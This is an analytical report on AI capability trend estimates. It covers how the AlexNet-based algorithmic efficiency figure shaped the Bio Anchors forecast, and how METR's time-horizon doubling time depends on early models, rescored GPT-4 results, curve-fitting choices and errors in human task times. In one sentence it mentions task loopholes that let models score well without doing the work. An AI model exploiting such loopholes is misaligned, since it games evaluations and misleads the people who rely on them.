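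Other choices lower the measured gain. AlexNet's designers had tuned it for roughly this accuracy, while later designers aimed for higher accuracy, and Hernandez and Brown did little to tune the later networks for the lower target. They did smooth the schedule that controls how fast those networks learn, which often raised measured efficiency two- to fourfold. Such a large effect from a minor training setting suggests that the 16-month figure is rough.

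The choice of baseline can change the halving time even when the dates and the target accuracy stay the same. VGG and GoogLeNet both appeared in September 2014. To reach AlexNet's accuracy, VGG-11 needed 61 times as much compute as EfficientNet-b0, while GoogLeNet needed 10 times as much. The halving time is about 10 months from VGG-11 and about 17 from GoogLeNet. Hernandez and Brown avoid this problem by counting only record holders, which excludes VGG-11. But they also report gains from other baselines, each measured at that system's own level of performance.

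| Baseline | Later system | Task | Gain | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | EfficientNet | Image recognition | 44× | 16 months |
| ResNet-50 | EfficientNet | Image recognition | 10× | 17 months |
| Seq2Seq | Transformer | Translation | 61× | 6 months |
| GNMT | Transformer | Translation | 9× | 4 months |
| AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | Go | 8× | 4 months |
| OpenAI Five | OpenAI Five Rerun | Dota 2, a video game | 5× | 25 days |

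The two image-recognition rates agree closely. This surprised Hernandez and Brown, who had worried that the result would depend on the accuracy level. But the two comparisons are not independent, because both end with the same family of networks. The faster rates come from short periods, and each of the two rates for games mostly reflects one research group's work.

Using AlexNet as the baseline also leaves out the progress that led to it. AlexNet's efficiency gain is 1 by definition, however much compute an older method would have needed to match it. Hernandez and Brown think this earlier progress could be larger than the progress they measured, and that the 44-fold figure may greatly understate the improvement in image recognition.

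### From vision to language

The evidence does not clearly show that efficiency improves faster in language models than in vision, because the estimate for vision depends on how it is measured. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) fitted a statistical model instead of tracking the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy, and found that efficiency doubled about every 9 months. The 95 per cent interval runs from 3.6 to 25.4 months, so the result is compatible with Hernandez and Brown's 16 months. It also counts improvements in the software that runs networks on graphics processors, which their measure may miss. Even so, changing the method within vision moved the central estimate most of the way to the later figure for language models.

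That figure comes from Epoch AI, and John Crox used it in a 2025 assessment of older forecasts. It has efficiency tripling every year, or doubling every 7.6 months. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective that discusses Crox's work, adds that later research found that the apparent rate varies by a factor of ten depending on the task's difficulty. On this account, matching AlexNet was an easy task with few improvements left to find, while many remained for frontier models. The explanation is plausible, but Hernandez and Brown's data give it limited support, since efficiency improved at nearly the same rate for the harder ResNet-50 target.

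### The figure's part in the biological anchors forecast

In 2020, the researcher Ajeya Cotra published a forecast of when AI might match human abilities, known as "Bio Anchors". It estimated how much compute such a system would need from biological anchors, such as the human brain or the whole of animal evolution. Cotra then projected how fast "effective compute", the amount of compute multiplied by how efficiently developers use it, would grow towards those levels. The forecast's central date was in the 2050s.

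Cotra's main source for the efficiency trend was Hernandez and Brown. A colleague's summary of an older study of six other fields suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months. Cotra chose a halving time longer than 16 months, reasoning that researchers could optimise directly for a narrow benchmark like ImageNet but not for a system that did not yet exist. Cotra acknowledged that this part of the report was weak, having done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends."

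Astral Codex Ten compares Cotra's assumed growth in algorithmic efficiency, about 1.3-fold a year, with the actual growth in Crox's figures, 3-fold a year. These rates imply doubling times of about 32 and 7.6 months. Hernandez and Brown's estimate, measured from AlexNet, was 16 months, so relying on it roughly halved the rate, and Cotra's downward adjustment halved it again. Blaming the whole error on AlexNet would be unfair to Hernandez and Brown, who had argued that their estimate of progress was probably too low.

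The retrospective describes the gap that effective compute had to cross as about twelve orders of magnitude, or 40 doublings. A simplified calculation that assumes constant growth gives a sense of the effect in years.

| Assumption about growth | Effective compute, growth per year | Years to cross the gap |
|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 3.6× | 22 |
| Efficiency at Hernandez and Brown's 16 months | 4.7× | 18 |
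| Efficiency at 3× a year | 8.3× | 13 |
| All of Crox's figures | 10.7× | 12 |

The AlexNet figure accounts for about five of the ten lost years and the adjustment for about four. Misjudging the required compute by a factor of ten would move the date by less than two years at the forecast growth rate. Critics had mostly attacked the biological anchors, which set the required compute, but the error in the growth rate moved the date more.

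Astral Codex Ten defends the forecast on the grounds that much else in it was right. Cotra's estimates of spending and the falling price of compute were close, and correcting the efficiency figure alone would have brought the forecast near current expectations. Cotra had also named efficiency as the least-researched of the model's four main components. In 2022, the researcher Marius Hobbhahn objected that the model used a single value for efficiency instead of a range. A range would have helped, because the published sensitivity checks gave less than a 10 per cent chance to timelines as short as today's median.

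Commenters on *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to the retrospective, disagreed about how far this excuses the result. One thought Cotra had been wrong in a way that left the method intact, while another thought it was a mistake to publish an estimate that needed so many caveats. The method looks sounder than its output, but the caveat about efficiency applied to the most important input. Hernandez and Brown's table included halving times of 4 and 6 months for translation, the task in it closest to what language models do. Running the forecast at those rates as well as at 16 months would have exposed the problem in 2020.

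## Extending METR's time-horizon line back to GPT-2

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures what AI models can do. Its best-known graph shows the length of software tasks that leading models can complete, starting with GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in February 2019. METR added GPT-2 and the next two models only after finding that a line through recent models had no stable slope.

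### From task results to a time horizon

The method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity on most of the tasks, and defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. The more than 800 human attempts took a total of 2,529 hours. The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 of the about 170 tasks themselves.

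AI models then tried each task about eight times, working through a scaffold, which is software that lets a model run commands and see the results. Each attempt counted as a success or a failure. For each model, the researchers fitted the curve

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people time t, and the fit chooses h and β. With natural logarithms, the same formula can be written as odds:

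p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

When t equals h, the odds are even, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. The other parameter, β, controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a one-hour horizon completes a third of two-hour tasks and two thirds of half-hour tasks. An 80 per cent chance means odds of 4 to 1, so that model's 80 per cent horizon is 15 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that 80 per cent horizons were four to six times shorter than 50 per cent ones, so β is at or a little below 1.

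A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the model works on it. A 50 per cent horizon also does not mean that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing every task of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

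The last step is an ordinary least-squares regression of log horizon on the date each developer announced its model. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the horizons are calculated without the release dates. The method therefore doesn't force the points onto a straight line.

### Why METR went back to 2019

The first exploratory line used two existing sets of tasks: HCAST, which has software tasks lasting from about a minute to 30 hours, and RE-Bench, which has eight-hour problems in machine-learning research. Nine models from 2023 and 2024 gave a doubling time of about six months. But only two of them, both versions of GPT-4, were from 2023, and the 2024 models alone gave about three months. Eight more doublings would take four years at the first rate and two at the second. Kwa and colleagues judged that no extrapolation from these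 data would be robust.

Including older models would lengthen the record, but they could not do the tasks. The stand-in for GPT-3 scored zero on both suites, a floor effect. So METR wrote 66 single-step tasks, called Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), that take people between 1 and 30 seconds. One task is to pick which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Others are to complete a word of code or do simple arithmetic.

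The task writers did not see any model's results while they worked. Otherwise they could have picked tasks, even unintentionally, that put the old models on the trend. They wrote 71 tasks and dropped those that more than one person failed.

### The 212-day line

Kwa and colleagues reported in March 2025 that, with the early models included, the time horizon had doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95 per cent interval of 171 to 249 days. A revised version of the paper, which adds OpenAI's o3 from April 2025, gives a doubling time of 207 days, with an interval of 166 to 240.

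The interval comes from recalculating the line 10,000 times, each time with a random resample of the task families, tasks and runs. It therefore accounts for chance in the choice of tasks, but not in which models came out when.

The published horizons can be used to check how much each model affects the line. *AI Doubling Rate*, a course page that reproduces METR's data, lists the three earliest horizons. Fitting a line to these and METR's figures for seven later models, up to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, again gives a doubling time of 212 days. The fit leaves out only o1-preview among the eleven frontier models of that period. The table shows the early points in this ten-model fit, with the first GPT-4 for comparison.

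| Model | Success on SWAA | Success on HCAST | 50% horizon | Leverage | Doubling time if the horizon were twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 40% | 0% (assumed) | 2.4 seconds | 0.55 | 227 days |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 65% | 0% | 8.9 seconds | 0.31 | 222 days |
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | 95% | 1% | 36.3 seconds | 0.13 | 216 days |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 98% | 23% | 5.4 minutes | 0.10 | 213 days |

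GPT-2 has more than half the maximum possible leverage, because it came out 15 months before the next model and seven of the ten models date from 2023 or later. Even so, a twofold error in its horizon changes the doubling time by only about two weeks, since the record covers more than ten doublings. Without GPT-2, the estimated doubling time is 202 days.

### How good are the early scores?

The researchers did not run GPT-2 on the longer tasks because its context window is too short for METR's scaffold. Instead, they gave it a score of zero on all of HCAST and RE-Bench. They justified this by pointing out that the far more capable GPT-3 substitute also scored zero there, and they found that removing the assumed zeros had a negligible effect. The assumption seems safe, since a model that fails most tasks lasting a few seconds would not complete many that last an hour.

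Lucky guesses probably make GPT-2 look somewhat better than it was. Some SWAA tasks are multiple choice, with a one-in-four chance of a correct guess, but the fitted success curve falls to zero on hard enough tasks. Kwa and colleagues say that guessing affects only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3 and does not meaningfully change their results, which is consistent with the small effect of a twofold error.

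OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so METR tested davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct in their place. OpenAI advertised these substitutes as equivalent, and METR plotted their results at the original models' release dates. If a substitute was better than the model it replaced, its point is too high for its date.

GPT-3.5's time horizon also falls in a range with few tasks. SWAA concentrates on tasks of 2 to 15 seconds, and most HCAST tasks take longer than 4 minutes. GPT-3.5 completed nearly all of the SWAA tasks and almost none of the HCAST tasks, so its 50 per cent point lies somewhere between the two, at a position that depends largely on the shape of the fitted curve. This alone has little effect on the trend line, because GPT-3.5 has little leverage on it.

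The transition between the two suites is a bigger worry. Kwa and colleagues note a jump in success rates there, and the pace of growth changes at the same place. The horizon doubled every 287 days from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5, every 115 days from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 (a ninefold increase in a year), and every 211 days from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The fastest growth on the graph therefore occurs where the kind of task changes, and that change may account for some of it.

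If so, all three early horizons would share an error. Doubling all of them lengthens the doubling time to 242 days, and halving them shortens it to 189 days. The early horizons may be too long because single-step tasks may be easier for a model than anything that requires using tools. Guessing and better substitutes would have the same effect. The horizons could also be too short because of how the tasks were timed. On HCAST tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. METR timed SWAA with a special web app that left out nearly all of this overhead, so SWAA tasks look short by comparison.

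The doubling time would fall outside METR's original interval only if the early horizons were too short by a factor of more than 2.3 or too long by a factor of about four. An error that large is possible, but none of the known problems would obviously cause one.

METR has not retested these models. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), running them on the enlarged task suite would have required significant changes to the scaffold. METR reused the old scores in the updated long-run line.

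### Predicting the old models from the new ones

Kwa and colleagues also checked whether recent data could predict the early points. They fitted a line to models from 2023 to 2025 using only HCAST and RE-Bench, which excluded the older models and the SWAA tasks. The doubling time was 191 days, close to the full line's 212. In the revised paper, the figures are 172 and 207 days, a wider gap that the researchers still consider within the margin of error.

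In May 2024, the trend through the recent models was at about 17 minutes. The table gives rough estimates for GPT-2 by extending that trend back to February 2019 at different rates.

| Doubling time | Implied horizon for GPT-2 |
|---|---|
| 191 days | 1.0 seconds |
| 172 days | 0.4 seconds |
| About three months (2024 models only) | Less than a thousandth of a second |
| METR's measurement | 2.4 seconds |

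The 191-day line, extended back more than five years, misses GPT-2 by a factor of 2.5. That is a respectable result but not a very demanding test, because the error bars on the recent trend were wide enough to fit quite different values for GPT-2. The early points are much more informative about the three-month rate. Growth cannot have been that fast for the whole period, or GPT-2 would have failed even at tasks that people do in an instant.

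The early points also make the estimate more precise. Fitting only the seven models from GPT-4 onwards, using their horizons on all the tasks, gives a doubling time of 210 days instead of 212, but the scatter of those points leaves a 95 per cent range of roughly 150 to 360 days. Adding the three early models narrows the range to between 190 and 240 days and makes the estimate far less dependent on a few models from a two-year period.

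### Why the slope is more reliable than the level

Two tasks that take a person the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI model. A suite with unusually easy tasks would give every model a longer horizon. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the slope of the line more than the horizon of any single model, because a shared error doesn't change the slope.

The line's level depends heavily on whom METR times. On a handful of real issues from METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. Contractors' times also predicted models' performance better. If METR had used maintainers' times and every horizon had come out 5 to 18 times shorter, the 212-day line would reach any given horizon 1.3 to 2.4 years later.

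An error in the slope would shift the forecast more than an error in the starting horizon. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. A horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, was eight doublings away, which would take 4.8 years at 218 days per doubling. Halving o1's horizon adds 0.6 years to the forecast, while doubling the doubling time adds 4.8 years.

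The argument for trusting the slope covers only errors that all the models share. The positions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 depend on SWAA, while those of the newest models depend on the longer tasks, so a timing error in either suite would change the slope. The longer tasks probably contain such an error. METR averages only successful human attempts, and people often failed long tasks more than half the time. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the listed lengths of these tasks are too short. If so, recent models' true horizons are longer than the graph shows, and growth has been faster. Analysis choices can also affect the two ends of the line differently. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent but had less effect on earlier ones.

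The paper contains a good example of how much an error at one end can affect the doubling time. As a check, the researchers also calculated horizons from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems whose lengths annotators had estimated. The doubling time was about 70 days, against 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The annotators had assumed familiarity with the code, which made the easy problems look much too short. METR assigned about 4 minutes to problems in the shortest category, but its contractors took an average of 33 minutes on four of them.

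Weaker models succeed mainly on easy problems, so the error mostly affected their horizons. Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024, had a horizon nearly eight times shorter on SWE-bench Verified than on METR's tasks, while o1's was slightly longer on SWE-bench Verified. The low horizons for early models made the trend line too steep. Kwa and colleagues recognised this and did not use the 70-day doubling time as their headline result.

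Nguyen and Fithian question whether every doubling on a line from seconds to hours represents the same amount of progress. They reanalysed 228 METR tasks and estimated each one's difficulty for AI models. Difficulty rose steadily with the time humans take over most of the range, but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Allowing for the flat stretch substantially changed the horizons of six models in the middle of the graph.

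The overall trend largely holds up despite this criticism. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted each model's estimated ability instead of its horizon and rescaled the results, the points were almost identical to METR's, so the straight line may measure ability better than it measures task length.

### The date of a one-month horizon

Kwa and colleagues extended the line to estimate when the horizon would reach one working month, and tested how much that date moved when they varied their data and methods. For each source of uncertainty, they made 10,000 random changes and recalculated the date. They resampled the tasks, runs and models, multiplied the human times by random factors, and changed how they weighted similar tasks and how strongly they smoothed the success curves.

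The revised paper's central estimate is mid-2029, with an 80 per cent interval about two years wide. The part of this test most relevant to GPT-2 is the resampling of models. Drawing eleven models at random with replacement leaves GPT-2 out about 35 per cent of the time, so many of the recalculated lines would have started later than 2019.

The interval is narrow because of the three early models. They barely change the central estimate, since the fit to all ten models reaches a one-month horizon in October 2029 and the fit to the seven recent ones reaches it in August 2029. But considering only the uncertainty in the slope, adding the early models narrows the range from between early 2028 and mid-2033 to between early 2029 and August 2030.

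That narrower range depends on a single growth rate that has held since 2019 and will continue to hold. The sensitivity analysis also included a line through the 2024 and 2025 models alone, which put half the probability in 2027 or even late 2026. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in that line because it was fitted to only seven models. They attributed most of their uncertainty to two things the analysis left out, future changes in the trend and the difference between test tasks and real work.

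### Early points and a change of pace

Measuring GPT-2 helps estimate the average growth rate since 2019, but it cannot show whether growth sped up in 2024. If the rate changed, the average does not describe growth either before or after the change. The researchers had a plausible reason to expect a change, since developers had begun training models specifically to carry out long sequences of actions. The researchers could not tell whether this training would keep growth faster or provide a one-time boost.

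One response is to use a method that gives the early points almost no weight. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 frontier models, including GPT-2, by minimising squared errors in the horizons themselves instead of their logarithms. The horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3.5 differ by about half a minute, which barely affects the fit when errors for the newest models are many minutes. The fitted curve was steepest in June 2025, and Ge and colleagues argued that a plateau was as well supported as continued exponential growth.

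The S-curve's forecast soon proved wrong. A curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the steepest point, which in this case fell around June 2025. METR's measured horizons were below two hours then, so the curve implied that they would stay below four. In January 2026, METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes, and by May it was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

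The logarithmic line has the opposite weakness, because its distant early points make it slow to reflect a change in the trend. The 212-day line puts the horizon at about 48 minutes on o3's release date, but the revised paper reports 110 minutes for o3. Kwa and colleagues calculated a probability of 0.006 that a model would be so far above the trend by chance. Yet the revision that added o3 shortened the doubling time by just five days.

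## How corrected scores for GPT-4 changed the doubling time

In January 2026, METR replaced its original task suite, TH1, with a larger one, TH1.1, and rescored 14 of its 33 models. Two versions of GPT-4 from 2023 scored much lower than before, while all five 2025 models in the published comparison scored higher. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the update added no newer model. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days.

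### New tasks and new software

METR expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73, all from HCAST, and removing 15. It also revised 53, changing the task definition, the human time or both. Most of the removed and revised tasks had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or loopholes that let a model score well without doing the work.

The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which gave tighter estimates for the strongest models. The upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times. But only 5 of the 31 long tasks have lengths measured from people's working times, and the rest have estimated lengths.

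METR also moved from Vivaria, its own software for running the tests, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. METR ran three models on the new tasks in both systems, so the effect of changing the software can be separated from the effect of changing the tasks. The table gives their 50 per cent horizons in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
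|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 116 | 119 |

The new tasks alone cut GPT-4o's horizon by a third and raised o3's by nearly a quarter. Changing the software as well made little further difference. On the old tasks, the software change had a larger effect, lowering o3 from 94 minutes to 78 and raising Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 122 to 164, but with no consistent direction among the stronger models. METR attributes most of the changes in scores to the tasks and to random variation between runs. The software cannot explain the change for the March 2023 GPT-4, because METR ran that model on the new tasks using the old software, Vivaria, before the model became unavailable.

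### Lower scores early, higher scores late

The table lists the models for which METR published both scores, again in minutes. The last column converts each change into doublings, so −1 would mean the horizon halved.

| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change | Change in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% | −0.63 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% | −1.24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% | +0.10 |
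| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% | +0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% | +0.23 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% | +0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% | +0.15 |

The early points went down and the late ones went up, so the line became steeper. Its slope would have stayed the same if every horizon had moved by the same factor.

Most of the new scores lie inside the old confidence intervals, but the new score for the November 2023 GPT-4 is outside its old interval of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes. The new doubling time of 131 days is barely inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days. That interval shows how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, but TH1.1 kept 155 of the 170 old tasks, so the change is more notable than the interval suggests.

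The lower GPT-4 scores are only partly corrections. METR considers the new suite better, but thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and so measure a slightly different trend. Some of GPT-4's old score came from faulty tasks, and some may have been a fair result on a different set of tasks. The published figures do not separate the two.

### The doubling time from two points

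A line from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 shows how much the early revision mattered. Opus 4.5 came out 986 days after the March 2023 version of GPT-4, and on the new scores its horizon is about 91 times as long (320/3.5). That is 6.51 doublings, or one every 151 days. From the November 2023 version to Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 6.47 times in 749 days, or once every 116 days.

Repeating the calculation with GPT-4's old score isolates the effect of revising it.

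| Starting point | Both scores old | Old GPT-4, new Opus 4.5 | Both scores new |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 172 days | 167 days | 151 days |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 147 days | 143 days | 116 days |

The corrected GPT-4 scores account for about four fifths of the reduction in doubling time from the March starting point and nearly nine tenths from the November one. The new score for Opus 4.5 accounts for only four or five days of the reduction in either case.

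The choice of which GPT-4 version to use as the anchor now matters more than the correction to either version's score. The two versions came out almost eight months apart with nearly identical horizons, so a trend line starting from the March version includes a long period with no measured progress. Extending the trend from Opus 4.5 to a horizon of one working month (167 hours) gives December 2027 if the March version is the anchor and June 2027 if the November version is. Neither choice is obviously wrong, and the 131-day fit falls between them.

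A line that starts at GPT-4 is also much more sensitive to its anchor than one that starts at GPT-2, because it covers fewer doublings. The two-point doubling time is 151 days, but it would be 131 days if the March 2023 GPT-4's true horizon were half the new score, and 179 days if it were twice the new score. A twofold error in GPT-2's horizon changed the doubling time of the line from 2019 by only about two weeks.

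### Why one line moved and the other did not

Fitting a line by least squares reduces this sensitivity but does not remove it. Six of the seven models in METR's table, all but Claude Opus 4, were at the frontier when they came out. A line fitted to their old scores gives a doubling time of 172 days, and one fitted to their new scores gives 137, close to METR's 165 and 131. Revising only the two GPT-4 scores gives 145 days, while revising only the other four gives 161. The GPT-4 scores have so much influence because the other four models all date from 2025. The March 2023 version alone has a leverage of 0.64.

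The GPT-4 revisions explain only part of the drop. METR's doubling time since 2024, which excludes both versions of GPT-4, also fell, from 109 days to 89. The measured horizon of GPT-4o, released in May 2024, fell by nearly half. The new tasks seem to have lowered the scores of that whole generation of models.

Adding GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to the six-model fit moves its start from 2023 to 2019 and makes the doubling time far more stable. It is 193 days with the old scores and 189 with the new ones. Revising only the two GPT-4 scores lengthens it by about a day, whereas the same revision shortens it by 27 days in the fit that starts in 2023. The effect is smaller in the longer fit because the two GPT-4 release dates lie on either side of the average date, so reducing their scores lowers the line without tilting it much.

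METR reused the early scores, so the unchanged 196-day figure is little evidence of whether they were accurate. Retesting might not have changed them much, because all the added tasks came from HCAST, where GPT-3 had scored zero and GPT-3.5 had scored 1 per cent. But if all three horizons had fallen by 35 per cent, as the March 2023 GPT-4's did, the doubling time in the nine-model fit would be 178 days instead of 189.

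### A mistake that made the line too steep

The January scores still contained a mistake, which METR corrected on 3 March 2026. Alexander Barry explains it in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. The software was meant to choose the success curve that best matched each model's results, but it also penalised each curve in proportion to β², where β is the curve's steepness. This penalty, a form of regularisation, which statisticians use to keep estimates away from extreme values, made every curve too shallow.

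A shallower curve lengthens the horizons of strong models and shortens those of weak ones. If a strong model completes 80 per cent of one-hour tasks, its odds of success are 4 to 1, and its 50 per cent horizon is 4 hours with β at 1. With β at 0.8, the curve falls to 50 per cent more slowly, and the horizon is 5.7 hours. A weak model that completes only 20 per cent of one-hour tasks has a horizon of 15 minutes with β at 1 and 10.6 minutes with β at 0.8.

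The actual effect was smaller than in this example. It was at most 20 per cent for recent models and less for earlier ones, but it still made the trend too steep. If Opus 4.5's horizon fell by the full 20 per cent and the March 2023 GPT-4's stayed the same, the two-point doubling time would rise from 151 days to 159, which would undo about half the effect of the GPT-4 revision.

Occasional failures on very easy tasks still make the curves too shallow. Under the formula, a strong model should almost never fail a task that takes a person a few seconds, so when it does, the whole fitted curve flattens. Barry tested this by changing every result on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better. A curve with only two parameters cannot fit easy and hard tasks separately, so doing better on tasks at a model's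 20 per cent horizon can lower its 80 per cent horizon, as METR (2026) notes.

Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 35 per cent. Barry compared the curves by fitting each one repeatedly, leaving out a different family of similar tasks each time, and checking how well it predicted the missing results. The curve that predicted best used the same steepness for every model. This makes sense for a small suite, because estimating a separate steepness for each model adds noise.

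The choice of tasks matters at least as much for the newest measurement. About 15 per cent of the suite is public, and leaving those tasks out cuts Opus 4.6's horizon by 40 per cent, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop comes from the five RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and Barry found no sign that the model had memorised them. Most other models' horizons changed by only 5 to 10 per cent, so the newest point depended more on a handful of tasks than the older points did.

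### Adding noise to estimate its effect

The curve also treats each task's human time as exact. Barry estimated the uncertainty by comparing different people's times on the same task, and by comparing researchers' estimates with measured times. About 80 per cent of individual times were within a factor of three of the true length, and 80 per cent of the estimates were within a factor of four.

Random errors of this kind probably make the strongest models' horizons too long, even though they make some listed task times too long and others too short. The strongest models' horizons depend most on the tasks with the longest listed times, which are disproportionately tasks whose times were overestimated. The same regression to the mean affects top scores on a benchmark.

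Barry used a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate", to estimate the size of this bias. Nobody can remove unknown errors from the task times, but it is easy to add more. The method measures how the horizon changes as the noise increases, then extends that relationship backwards to zero noise. Barry created 200 altered datasets at each noise level and fitted

h(λ) = h(0) × e^(bλ)

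Here h(0) is the horizon from the original data, and b measures how strongly noise affects it. λ is the amount of added noise, where 1 equals the amount already in the data. Setting λ to −1 gives the estimate without noise, h(0) × e^(−b).

For Opus 4.6, adding one more dose of noise multiplied the fitted horizon by about 1.57, so removing the existing dose divides it by the same factor, from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The adjustment also brought the estimates from different success curves closer together, with four of them falling between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes.

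These figures are less precise than they look. The simulated effect of one extra dose of noise ranged from nothing to a 150 per cent increase, and SIMEX has to assume that the pattern continues into a range with no data. A simpler check, capping every task at eight hours, lowered recent horizons by only 10 to 15 per cent.

According to the SIMEX results, noise made little difference to the 50 per cent horizon of any model before Opus 4.5. The bias therefore raises only the latest horizons and leaves GPT-4, the early anchor, almost unchanged. With the March 2023 GPT-4 held at 3.5 minutes, the two-point doubling time to Opus 4.6 is 138 days with the published horizon and 151 days with the adjusted one.

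### GPT-4's place on a flat stretch

The old and new scores of both GPT-4 versions lie between 2 and 30 minutes, a range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are barely harder for AI models. The November 2023 GPT-4's score dropped from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, a change of 1.24 doublings, yet tasks of those two lengths are about equally hard for a model. Because difficulty changes so little in this range, a small difference in ability can change a model's horizon a lot. This makes GPT-4 a poor anchor if the aim is to find out exactly how long a task it could do.

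The evidence for the flat stretch is good. Nguyen and Fithian analysed the data with two methods that allow for it and tested them on task families left out of the fitting. Both methods did better than a straight-line version on all 12 measures of accuracy, and much of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of those models' new horizons fell outside METR's 95 per cent intervals. For the strongest models, the methods gave almost the same success curves. The problem is therefore concentrated in the GPT-4 era, where any line drawn from 2023 starts.

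METR's points may still be placed more accurately than they are labeled. METR calculates each horizon from a model's results on every task, and most tasks lie outside the flat stretch. This is probably why Nguyen and Fithian's ability estimates, once rescaled, were almost identical to METR's horizons. The match supports the spacing of the points along the line, including GPT-4's, but it does not confirm the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian chose the two constants in the rescaling to bring the abilities as close as possible to the horizons, which gives both series nearly the same overall slope. They do not challenge the exponential growth.

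### Errors in human times that cancel

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, late November 2026) tested how uncertainty in human completion times affects the trend line. It covered tasks that only a few people had timed, tasks that nobody had completed, and failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, while the horizons changed much more. An error as large as the typical difference between people moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent.

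The doubling time hardly changed when ErnestScribbler varied the human times by these large amounts, but TH1.1 shortened it by a fifth because METR changed the tasks themselves. A doubling time that is robust to errors in the human times can therefore still be sensitive to the choice of tasks. Barry considers that choice the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction for a single horizon.

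Some algebra shows which errors in human times cancel. Suppose a task's recorded length t′ depends on its true length t as

t′ = c × t^k

The constant c makes every task too long or too short by the same factor, and k describes an error that changes with task length. If the true horizon doubles every D days, the recorded horizon grows by a factor of 2^k in that time, so the recorded doubling time is D/k. This doesn't depend on c, so only k changes the slope.

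The table applies three possible errors to the March 2023 GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. The failed-attempts case assigns the extremes of ErnestScribbler's range to the two models in the way that changes the slope most.

| Assumption | GPT-4 (minutes) | Opus 4.5 (minutes) | Doubling time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published scores | 3.5 | 320 | 151 |
| All tasks really take 2.3 times as long | 8.1 | 736 | 151 |
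| Failed attempts add 28% for GPT-4 and 47% for Opus 4.5 | 4.5 | 470 | 147 |
| Only the hard tasks really take longer, by a factor of 1.65 | 3.5 | 528 | 136 |

A 2.3-fold error shared by all tasks does not change the doubling time, but a smaller error confined to the hard tasks shortens it by 10 per cent. Independent errors in individual tasks partly average out, except for the bias Barry found among the longest tasks.

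A doubling time that was steady for past models also may not hold for future ones. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss fitted four growth curves to the TH1.1 results. The curves fit the past data about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

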